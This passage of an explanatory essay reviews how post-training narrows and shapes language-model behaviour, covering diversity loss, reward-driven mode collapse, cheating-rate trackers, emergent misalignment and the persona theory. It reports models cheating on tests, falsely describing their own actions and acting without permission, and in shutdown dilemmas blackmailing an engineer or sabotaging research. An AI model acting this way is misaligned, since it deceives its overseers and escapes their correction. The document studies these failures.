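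| Task | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among broken programs, while nearly all the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers. The study's summary puts the share of lost variety that was among acceptable answers lower, at 83% for IFEval, between 57% and 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval, but the tasks come in the same order. The HumanEval figure is shaky because the base model solved only 14% of those problems even with 16 attempts, which leaves few correct answers to compare.

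This loss of variety makes voting less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, but it raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score, because it selects the misconception whenever that is the model's most common answer.

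Contested questions have no correct answers to compare, so the split doesn't apply to them. The Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts about people's values. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, and Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of views or inconsistency.

### How far the Olmo result reaches

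All 13 models belong to one family and are small by current standards. The researchers also used one temperature throughout. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1 to 0.6 reduced its diversity by only about 11%, so temperature can't explain a 62% fall. But the researchers didn't try raising the finished models' temperature to recover variety.

The comparison between the Think and Instruct routes is also confounded, because the two models had different starting points. The Instruct model's developers began with the Think model after its first stage, when it had already lost 62% of its variety, and trained it on the broader examples, which brought some of the variety back. The 38% loss is the net result of both steps. Nobody knows how much variety the broader examples would have removed from a fresh base model.

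Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little, which makes their 93% less impressive. They got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K questions right at the first attempt, about the same as the base model. The kind of reward mattered too. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Karouzos and colleagues also had the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this doesn't restore variety. That holds for most tasks, and accuracy fell sharply, by 32 points on HumanEval. But on summaries of forum posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, so some of the base model's variety was still there. Some of its weaknesses also remained, as the judge preferred these summaries to human-written ones 12.5% of the time, compared with 38% when the model reasoned first.

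### Why rewards favour one answer

Suppose a model prompted to name a puppy outputs "Biscuit" half the time and "Maple" half the time, and 55% of people prefer "Biscuit". A reward model usually turns this preference into a difference between the two names' scores, here $\ln(55/45)$, or 0.20. Reward training ideally multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the name's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The odds of "Biscuit" therefore grow by a factor of $e^{0.20/\beta}$, which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

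| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Growth in the odds | Share of "Biscuit" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 98% |
| 0.02 | 23,000 times | 99.996% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model's answers split in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. With a weaker penalty, a small majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers.

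Many developers now train on checkable rewards with no penalty at all, as the Olmo team did. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case for a simplified model that picks one answer from a list. For two answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and a reward gap of $\Delta$, their equation comes to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

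The right side stays above zero until $p$ reaches 1, so the better answer keeps getting more likely until the other has no probability left. Halving the gap doubles the time this takes but doesn't change the final result.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse is unavoidable when the rewards are equal. Their equation supports this if the model also has a worse third answer, but not if it has only two equally rewarded answers, because then the reward gap is zero and the probabilities don't change. Suppose "cat" and "car" both get a reward of 1 and "moon" gets nothing. As long as the model sometimes writes "moon", both good answers gain probability, but "cat" gains faster because the model writes it more often and so is rewarded for it more often. In one of their experiments, a program could get the same top reward at several places on a grid, and after standard training it almost always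 went to the same one.

Their remedy divides each reward by how often the model already gives that answer. Training then makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so two answers worth 1.0 and 0.9 end up at about 53% and 47%. On the grid, the program learned to visit all the best places.

This theory can be reconciled with the Olmo result, where rewards without a penalty left 93% of the diversity, because the theory describes the end of a very long training run and the RL-Zero models stopped early. A mathematics checker also gives every correct solution the same reward, however it is written. Rewards push towards fewer answers, but in Olmo's case the example answers had a much larger effect.

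### When a model loses the other side

It's fine for an assistant to suggest a meat dish by default if it switches as soon as a user mentions being vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability to switch. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each option expresses one side of one of six cultural differences, such as putting the individual or the group first. For each difference, they trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other, using versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

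After a small part of the first pass through the examples, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, subjects the researchers had left out of training. With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to answer from the other side. When they failed on a multiple-choice question, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. Their ability to follow these instructions also declined when they wrote answers in their own words, but later and more slowly.

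Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models couldn't identify the other side's answer or could identify it but didn't give it. They showed the models a description of one side and asked which option matched it. When a model failed to follow the instruction on a question, it usually also failed to recognise the matching option. Brief training on recognition questions raised the Llama model's ability to recognise both sides, and to follow instructions for both, from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed the same. The recognition prompts closely resembled the instructions, so some of that recovery may come from familiar wording.

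The effect is probably much weaker in commercial assistants, because their developers don't train on a single set of one-sided questions. But the experiment shows that training can narrow more than a model's default answers. Rewording the request made no difference, so the trained models were extremely predictable but also less useful to anyone on the other side.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep a range of views in a model's answers. The developer decides how often each view should appear, and training penalises the model when its answers drift from those shares. In early tests on a small Llama model, this brought answers on one subject closer to the chosen mix while rewards moved the model to one side on another subject.

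### How the goblins got in

When later training has greatly narrowed a model's outputs, someone who has seen a few of its answers can guess the next one. The habits that the rewards favour may still surprise the model's developers, and OpenAI's goblins are the best-documented example.

ChatGPT users could once choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI used a reward signal during later training to teach its models this style. OpenAI says that in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, it first looked into how often its models mentioned goblins and gremlins. Since that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

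The habit was much stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

Investigators then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and creature metaphors happened to score well on it. As the puppy example shows, training can turn a small preference in the reward into a large one in the model.

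Goblins also turned up for people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, which is harder to explain. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if the number of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins rose from 10 to 50 in every 1,000, the number of other responses mentioning them might rise from 0.1 to 0.5 in every 1,000. OpenAI points out that reinforcement learning doesn't confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded, and people who explain models by their character would expect this.

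Reusing the model's own writing probably made the problem worse. Developers often use outputs from one round of training as example answers in a later one. Playful answers that mentioned goblins earned high rewards, some of them became examples, and the next model learned to mention goblins from those examples as well. When the company searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off.

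GPT-5.4's reasoning version mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI fixed the rewards and the training data too late for GPT-5.5. The evidence that the reward favoured creatures is good, because the investigators compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is more indirect, because it consists of the two rates rising together. OpenAI didn't report training a second model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

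### Cheating on tasks

Rewards can also teach a model to satisfy a checker without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent rewarded when all tests pass might delete a failing test. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully because a model can settle on an unintended solution that scores well. The security company Gray Swan also says models often learn reward hacking in training, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

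In late 2026 Gray Swan published a tracker that compares how often current models do this over 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

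All five models learned to predict text in pretraining, so that stage alone can't account for a range this wide. This supports the view that what developers do afterwards matters a great deal. But the models come from four companies and also differ in size, pretraining data and the software around them, any of which could affect the result. To isolate the effect of later training, a study would need to put one base model through several kinds of it, as the Olmo study did for diversity.

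The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's tracker but 11% of the time on CheatBench, a measure from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench. Muse Spark 1.3 had the second lowest, 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gemini scored 75% and Grok 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating, which suggests that part of each rate reflects the prompt.

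Cheating is also hard to count. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to review what an agent did and flag any step outside the rules. This monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

An average rate also doesn't show whether a model cheats on the same tasks every time, which an operator could plan around, or at random.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

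Developers sometimes discover how a model behaves only when they test it shortly before release. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

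GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and it was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up too easily. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said developers have to find the right line between keeping a model within its permissions and making it persist when it "hits friction". Training that rewards a model for finishing the job could plausibly lead it to exceed its permissions, just as a reward for playfulness produced goblins.

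That is only a guess about the cause, because OpenAI hasn't said which stage of training made the model worse. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. This doesn't prove that OpenAI solved the problem, because cheating on a test is different from giving a user a false report or using a tool without permission.

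## The case that behaviour is predictable at the level of character

Some researchers think that exact words are the wrong thing to predict about a language model, and that its answers look fairly regular to someone who can describe the character behind them. In the same way, nobody knows which words a colleague will use in tomorrow's meeting, but anyone who has worked with her for a year can guess whether she will admit a mistake. If a model that cheats on coding tasks is also more likely to lie to its users, as we would expect of a person, a test for cheating is more useful because it also gives evidence about lying.

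### An author and its characters

Much pretraining text is about people. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a model has to work out what David wants and what he would do about it. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave a story like this to the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had David write a lukewarm reference. They use "persona" for any character a model can portray, whether a real person, an invented one or a robot from a film.

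The idea is older than the name. In 2022 a writer who goes by janus argued, in an essay called *Simulators*, that a base model isn't a person with opinions. It is more like a simulation that can run many different people, much as the same laws of physics apply to everyone. Marks and colleagues list this among several forerunners and claim no originality. Their theory, the persona selection model, concerns what happens to those characters after pretraining:

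1. In pretraining, the model learns to portray a huge range of personas.
2. Developers then lay out each conversation as a script with two parts, a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Even a base model can do this if the script opens with examples of helpful answers.
3. Later training settles what sort of character the Assistant is, such as knowledgeable, polite and unwilling to help with crimes. It mostly selects and refines personas the model could already portray.
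4. To forecast what the assistant will do in a new situation, people should therefore ask what that character would do.

If the fourth step is right, two users who get differently worded answers are still talking to the same character. The wording can have 30 bits of entropy even though the character varies very little.

### Training as evidence about a character

The theory also gives a way to forecast the effects of training. For a training example with input $x$ and output $y$, it asks what sort of character would respond to $x$ with $y$, and it predicts that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues discuss but don't fully accept, training works like updating on evidence. The new weight of each character $c$ is

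$$w_{\text{new}}(c) \;\propto\; w_{\text{old}}(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

where $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the chance that this character would give that output. This is the rule behind the example of the four sentences of verse, except that the evidence now arrives in training rather than in a prompt.

Suppose the Assistant starts with a weight of 98.9% on being careful and honest, 1% on being careless and 0.1% on being malicious. Suppose also that a careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of simple tasks, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 50%. With these invented numbers, training on insecure code has the following effect.

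| Insecure examples in a row | Careful and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Carelessness gains the most weight at first, but malice ends up with more over a longer run, because a careless programmer would sometimes get the code right. If the user asked for insecure code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so their weights stay the same.

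### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The theory's main test is an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a well-behaved assistant model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers intend. Nadaf (2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

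A second language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, to measure how far the effect spread. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Most answers were still acceptable, but 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

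Betley and colleagues then trained models on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The persona theory explains this easily, since writing a flawed program for a teacher who wants one reveals nothing bad about the writer.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These other behaviours stopped when the training prompts explicitly asked Claude to cheat. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, compares the two kinds of training to a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

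Nadaf repeated the security-course comparison and got a different result. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the original assistant gave no misaligned answers. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the reframing didn't help. Nadaf also calculated how strongly the first step of training pushed the model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of prompts. As expected, the plain insecure code pushed harder on 69% of them, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both kinds of training shared. The clear result in the original experiment may need a model that is better at picking up intent.

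### Signs of a character inside the model

Marks and colleagues also rely on studies of the network's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after training of this kind. It found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in the misaligned versions, and turning this pattern up or down increased or reduced the bad behaviour. The pattern also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that the bad examples pushed the model towards a type of character it had already learned in pretraining.

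Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the network's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. When he blocked the directions of activity that separated the two readings throughout the bad training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding these directions to the original assistant's activity made it misaligned without any bad training.

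That is strong evidence that the effect works through something like a general "reckless speaker" setting in this model. It is weaker evidence about where the setting comes from, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through later training. Blocking the setting also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate learning the task from learning to be reckless in general.

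Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with helpful, professional characters close to the Assistant's end. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models, which is evidence about where the Assistant comes from. Pushing a model away from the Assistant's end made it lose track of being an AI assistant, and emotional conversations could move it some distance that way without any tampering.

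Some of the cited behaviour is hard to explain unless models imitate characters from their training text. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward claiming that goal.

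### Forecast or hindsight

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), and Marks and colleagues published their account of it the following year. The general idea came before the discovery. A persona hypothesis held that training a model on some true facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones, by moving it towards a truthful character. But that is much less specific than forecasting that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise dictators.

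One critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that it was acting like a careless but kind character. A defender of the theory answered that the examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, the code in about a sixth of them gives every user of the computer full access to a file, though nobody asked for that. In each example the assistant fills in only a few missing lines, and those lines always contain a security hole.

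The table of invented numbers supports the defender, since a programmer who is careless only some of the time becomes an unlikely explanation after ten holes in ten tasks. But if training were updating on evidence, 6,000 such examples should leave almost no weight on any character but the malicious one, yet the model misbehaved in only 6% to 20% of its answers. This doesn't refute the theory, because a malicious character might hide its malice most of the time, but it does mean that nobody could have calculated either figure from the theory.

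In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. It would be harder to argue here that the theory also predicts a different result, and even the critic conceded that this was a better case.

### Good advice spreads, good examples may not

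If an assistant has one character, training that improves its behaviour in one setting should improve it in others. Anthropic researchers have reported evidence for and against this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude runs as an agent inside a company, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and has access to emails revealing the engineer's affair. It sometimes blackmailed the engineer. The other two dilemmas gave it the chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Averaged over all three, it misbehaved 22% of the time. The obvious remedy was to train it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant refuses. The table compares this with other training data.

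| Added training data | Amount, in tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant refuses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant refuses and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the data for the last row, the assistant helps a person think through a dilemma in an ordinary chat but never faces one itself. This worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour, the rate went back up to 19%.

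The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on the audits that Kutasov and colleagues had held back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the test-like training and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received it.

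Kutasov and colleagues explain the original failures in terms close to the persona theory. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Given tools and a dramatic plot, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

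In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, gave a much less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the first, obvious remedy they tried generalised poorly. Lindsey's remark still counts against reading their later success too broadly. Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it had more than half a year's further experience with them when Lindsey wrote.

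The strict version of the theory also has trouble explaining why training on plain refusals worked so poorly. A character that always refuses to blackmail is about 144 times likelier to produce twenty refusals in a row than one that refuses 78% of the time, so 10,000 examples should have eliminated the second character. Yet the blackmail rate fell only from 22% to 15%. The model must have learned something narrower than "this character doesn't do such things", perhaps that it should refuse in scenes like those it was trained on.

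A looser version can still explain why reasons worked better than refusals. Plenty of characters would pass up a chance to blackmail someone, including some who didn't notice it or feared getting caught. Far fewer would explain at length why it is wrong, so an explanation narrows down the character more. But this account, too, came after the fact. Kutasov and colleagues call the success of the advice data surprising, even though they work at the company where the theory took shape.

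### Where character is no help

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one end of the range they describe, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and any goals belong to the Assistant. At the other end, it is like a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask, with aims of its own that nobody could infer from the mask. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to change character whenever a user lost interest, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

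One of their experiments rules out the simplest version of the operating-system picture. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability puzzle (heads) or ask it for a program to poison a city's water (tails). They cut the message off just before the result and had the model write the user's next word. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations, the base model was usually close to 50/50. So the Assistant's preferences had influenced the words the post-trained model wrote for the user, and that model was no longer only predicting what a user would say.

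Other behaviour has nothing to do with character. A model may claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, and apologised. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder programmers use, it responded with a long piece of computer code. Marks and colleagues attribute most such mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who gets it wrong. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but a theory is hard to prove wrong if it counts human-like behaviour as support and everything else as a failure to portray the character.

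Character also predicts the general type of a habit better than the specific habit. Knowing that OpenAI had trained a playful persona wouldn't have led anyone to expect its models to mention goblins, let alone in answers to people who hadn't chosen that persona.

The theory may also fit future models less well. Networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from rewards alone, with no human games to copy or human character to draw on. The more of a language model's training consists of rewards, the more room it has to develop habits that no person or fictional robot ever had. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory weakening during 2025, when later training grew a great deal, but they think it could.

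### What pretraining contributes

Supporters of the first view attribute a model's enormous range of behaviour to pretraining. On the persona view, pretraining also gives that range some order. Traits occur together in a model because they occur together in the text it was trained on, so one trait is evidence about others. A company that has seen an assistant lie about its work has a reason to check whether it also breaks rules, and can say roughly what that would look like.

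Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations…from pretraining". If he is right, dangerous behaviour is more likely to look like ambition or resentment, which people have a lot of practice at spotting, than like something alien.

Bundling can also make behaviour worse, since an assistant that learns one bad habit in a simulated game might acquire several related ones. Pretraining text also includes many stories in which AIs turn on people. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Developers can therefore influence an assistant's behaviour by choosing which characters the model reads about.

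### Forecasts made in advance

A fair test would require researchers to write down, before training, which unrelated behaviours will change, in which direction and roughly by how much. It would also need a case where a rival explanation implies a different result. Nadaf describes one such explanation, in which emergent misalignment is broad because adjusting the network for one task happens to disturb the parts that control others, without any inference about character.

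The two explanations predict different results when researchers spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects instead of one. The persona theory implies more misalignment, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a generally bad adviser. If the broader misalignment is only a by-product, dividing the data should dilute it. Nadaf found more misalignment with four subjects than with one, and more than he got by merging separately trained changes or by mixing harmless data in the same way. This is the best evidence of 2026 for the persona theory, though it comes from a single mid-sized model.

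One prediction failed in the same study. In its strongest form, the theory implies that a model could change character and still predict text almost as well as before. Nadaf looked for a direction that allowed this and found none. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the character directions as along random ones.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by a team led by Chloe Li, in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The team trained two copies of a model on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Before that, one copy had read documents explaining these tastes by pro-American values, and the other had read documents explaining them by affordability. Because the researchers chose these explanations before the cheese training, they knew which way each copy's preferences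 should shift. The first copy went on to favour pro-American positions on policy, and the second to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

Li and colleagues also used the method on dilemmas in which an agent learns it is about to be shut down. The average rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 68% to 5% in another. They haven't checked whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap, since most commercial assistants go through a lot of it.

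It's also possible to forecast a model's behaviour without a theory of character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the network's activity as it read each test question, before any narrow training, and could predict from it how aligned the answers to that question would be afterwards. Activity from the base model also worked, so pretraining already partly determines which questions will get misaligned answers.

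People choosing between finished models need to know whether a model's conduct in tests carries over to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that reasoned most about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do the opposite. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test would probably have shown which of two models was more careful, even though its results were a poor guide to how often either would ignore a warning.

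## Would a model that always repeats itself be predictable?

Engineers can make a language model give exactly the same answer every time it receives the same request. This removes the unpredictability that comes from sampling and serving, but people mostly need to predict answers to requests that nobody has sent before, and repeatability helps little with those.

### Fixed rules and surprising results

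A program that always gives the same result for the same input can still be hard to predict. One such program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232 on the way. Hardly anyone would guess that 27 behaves so differently from 26 without running the program.

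In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. Both proofs depend on programs that can run forever. A language model with a maximum answer length always stops, so anyone can find out how a repeatable model answers a particular request by sending it that request.

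Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same request, nobody could try every request. With a vocabulary as large as the K2 Team's, there are about $10^{54}$ possible requests of only ten tokens. People have to generalise from the requests they have tried, which works only if similar requests get similar answers.

Some results are easy to predict even when the steps towards them aren't. Anyone who could foresee every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program, but a beginner can safely predict that it will win. The program's results also become more predictable as it improves. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that an AI's actions become harder, and eventually impossible, to predict as it gets more intelligent, which is plausible for the chess program's individual moves but not for its results.

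### The same question in other words

Language models often give different answers to similar requests. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, at temperature zero, on 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. One language model rewrote every problem in several ways, for example more politely, as a story, for a chef or a farmer, or as a series of smaller questions. A second model removed any version whose correct answer had changed, leaving about 20 versions per problem, and a third marked the answers.

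| Model and test | Right on every version | Right on the original | Right on at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 21.4% | 80.6% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

Averaged over all 24 pairs of model and test, the gap between the first and last columns was 74.7 points.

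The first column makes the models look worse than they would to someone who asks once, because it counts a problem as lost if the model gets even one of the 20 versions wrong. If each version had an independent 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, only 36% of right answers would stay right across all 20. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak ones often gain. Much of this difference is arithmetic, since a model that already gets 95% right can gain at most five points.

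A user can't easily tell which answers depend on the wording. The models' confidence is a partial guide at best. Rewording made 38.1% of their least confident right answers wrong, compared with 18.5% of their most confident ones. The kind of change is a better guide. Splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% of right answers wrong, while adding blank space made 11.7% wrong, and the most damaging changes were largely the same across the eight models.

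These figures are probably too high. No person checked the rewritten problems or the marking, and when Thakur and colleagues used other models for those jobs, the average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. Their main example is also doubtful. Phi-4 solved a problem about the total thickness of four books, then replied that it had too little information when the problem became a series of smaller questions. The paper prints only parts of this version, and none of them include the thicknesses, so the rewriting may have dropped them. The researchers also asked each question only once, so rounding on the server may explain a few of the changed answers.

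*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study, found smaller effects, but in leading commercial models too. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of its altered questions, and 99.8% of the checked cases kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

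| Model | Typos and word spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

An average score can hide changes in individual answers, because a change in the form of the questions may break some answers and fix others. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance in a model's results into a part due to the question and a part due to its form. If a model gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right in every version, none of the variance is due to form. If it gets every question right in eight versions out of ten, its average is also 80%, but all of the variance is due to form. Form accounted for about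 half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each test once, so these shares also include any ordinary run-to-run variation.

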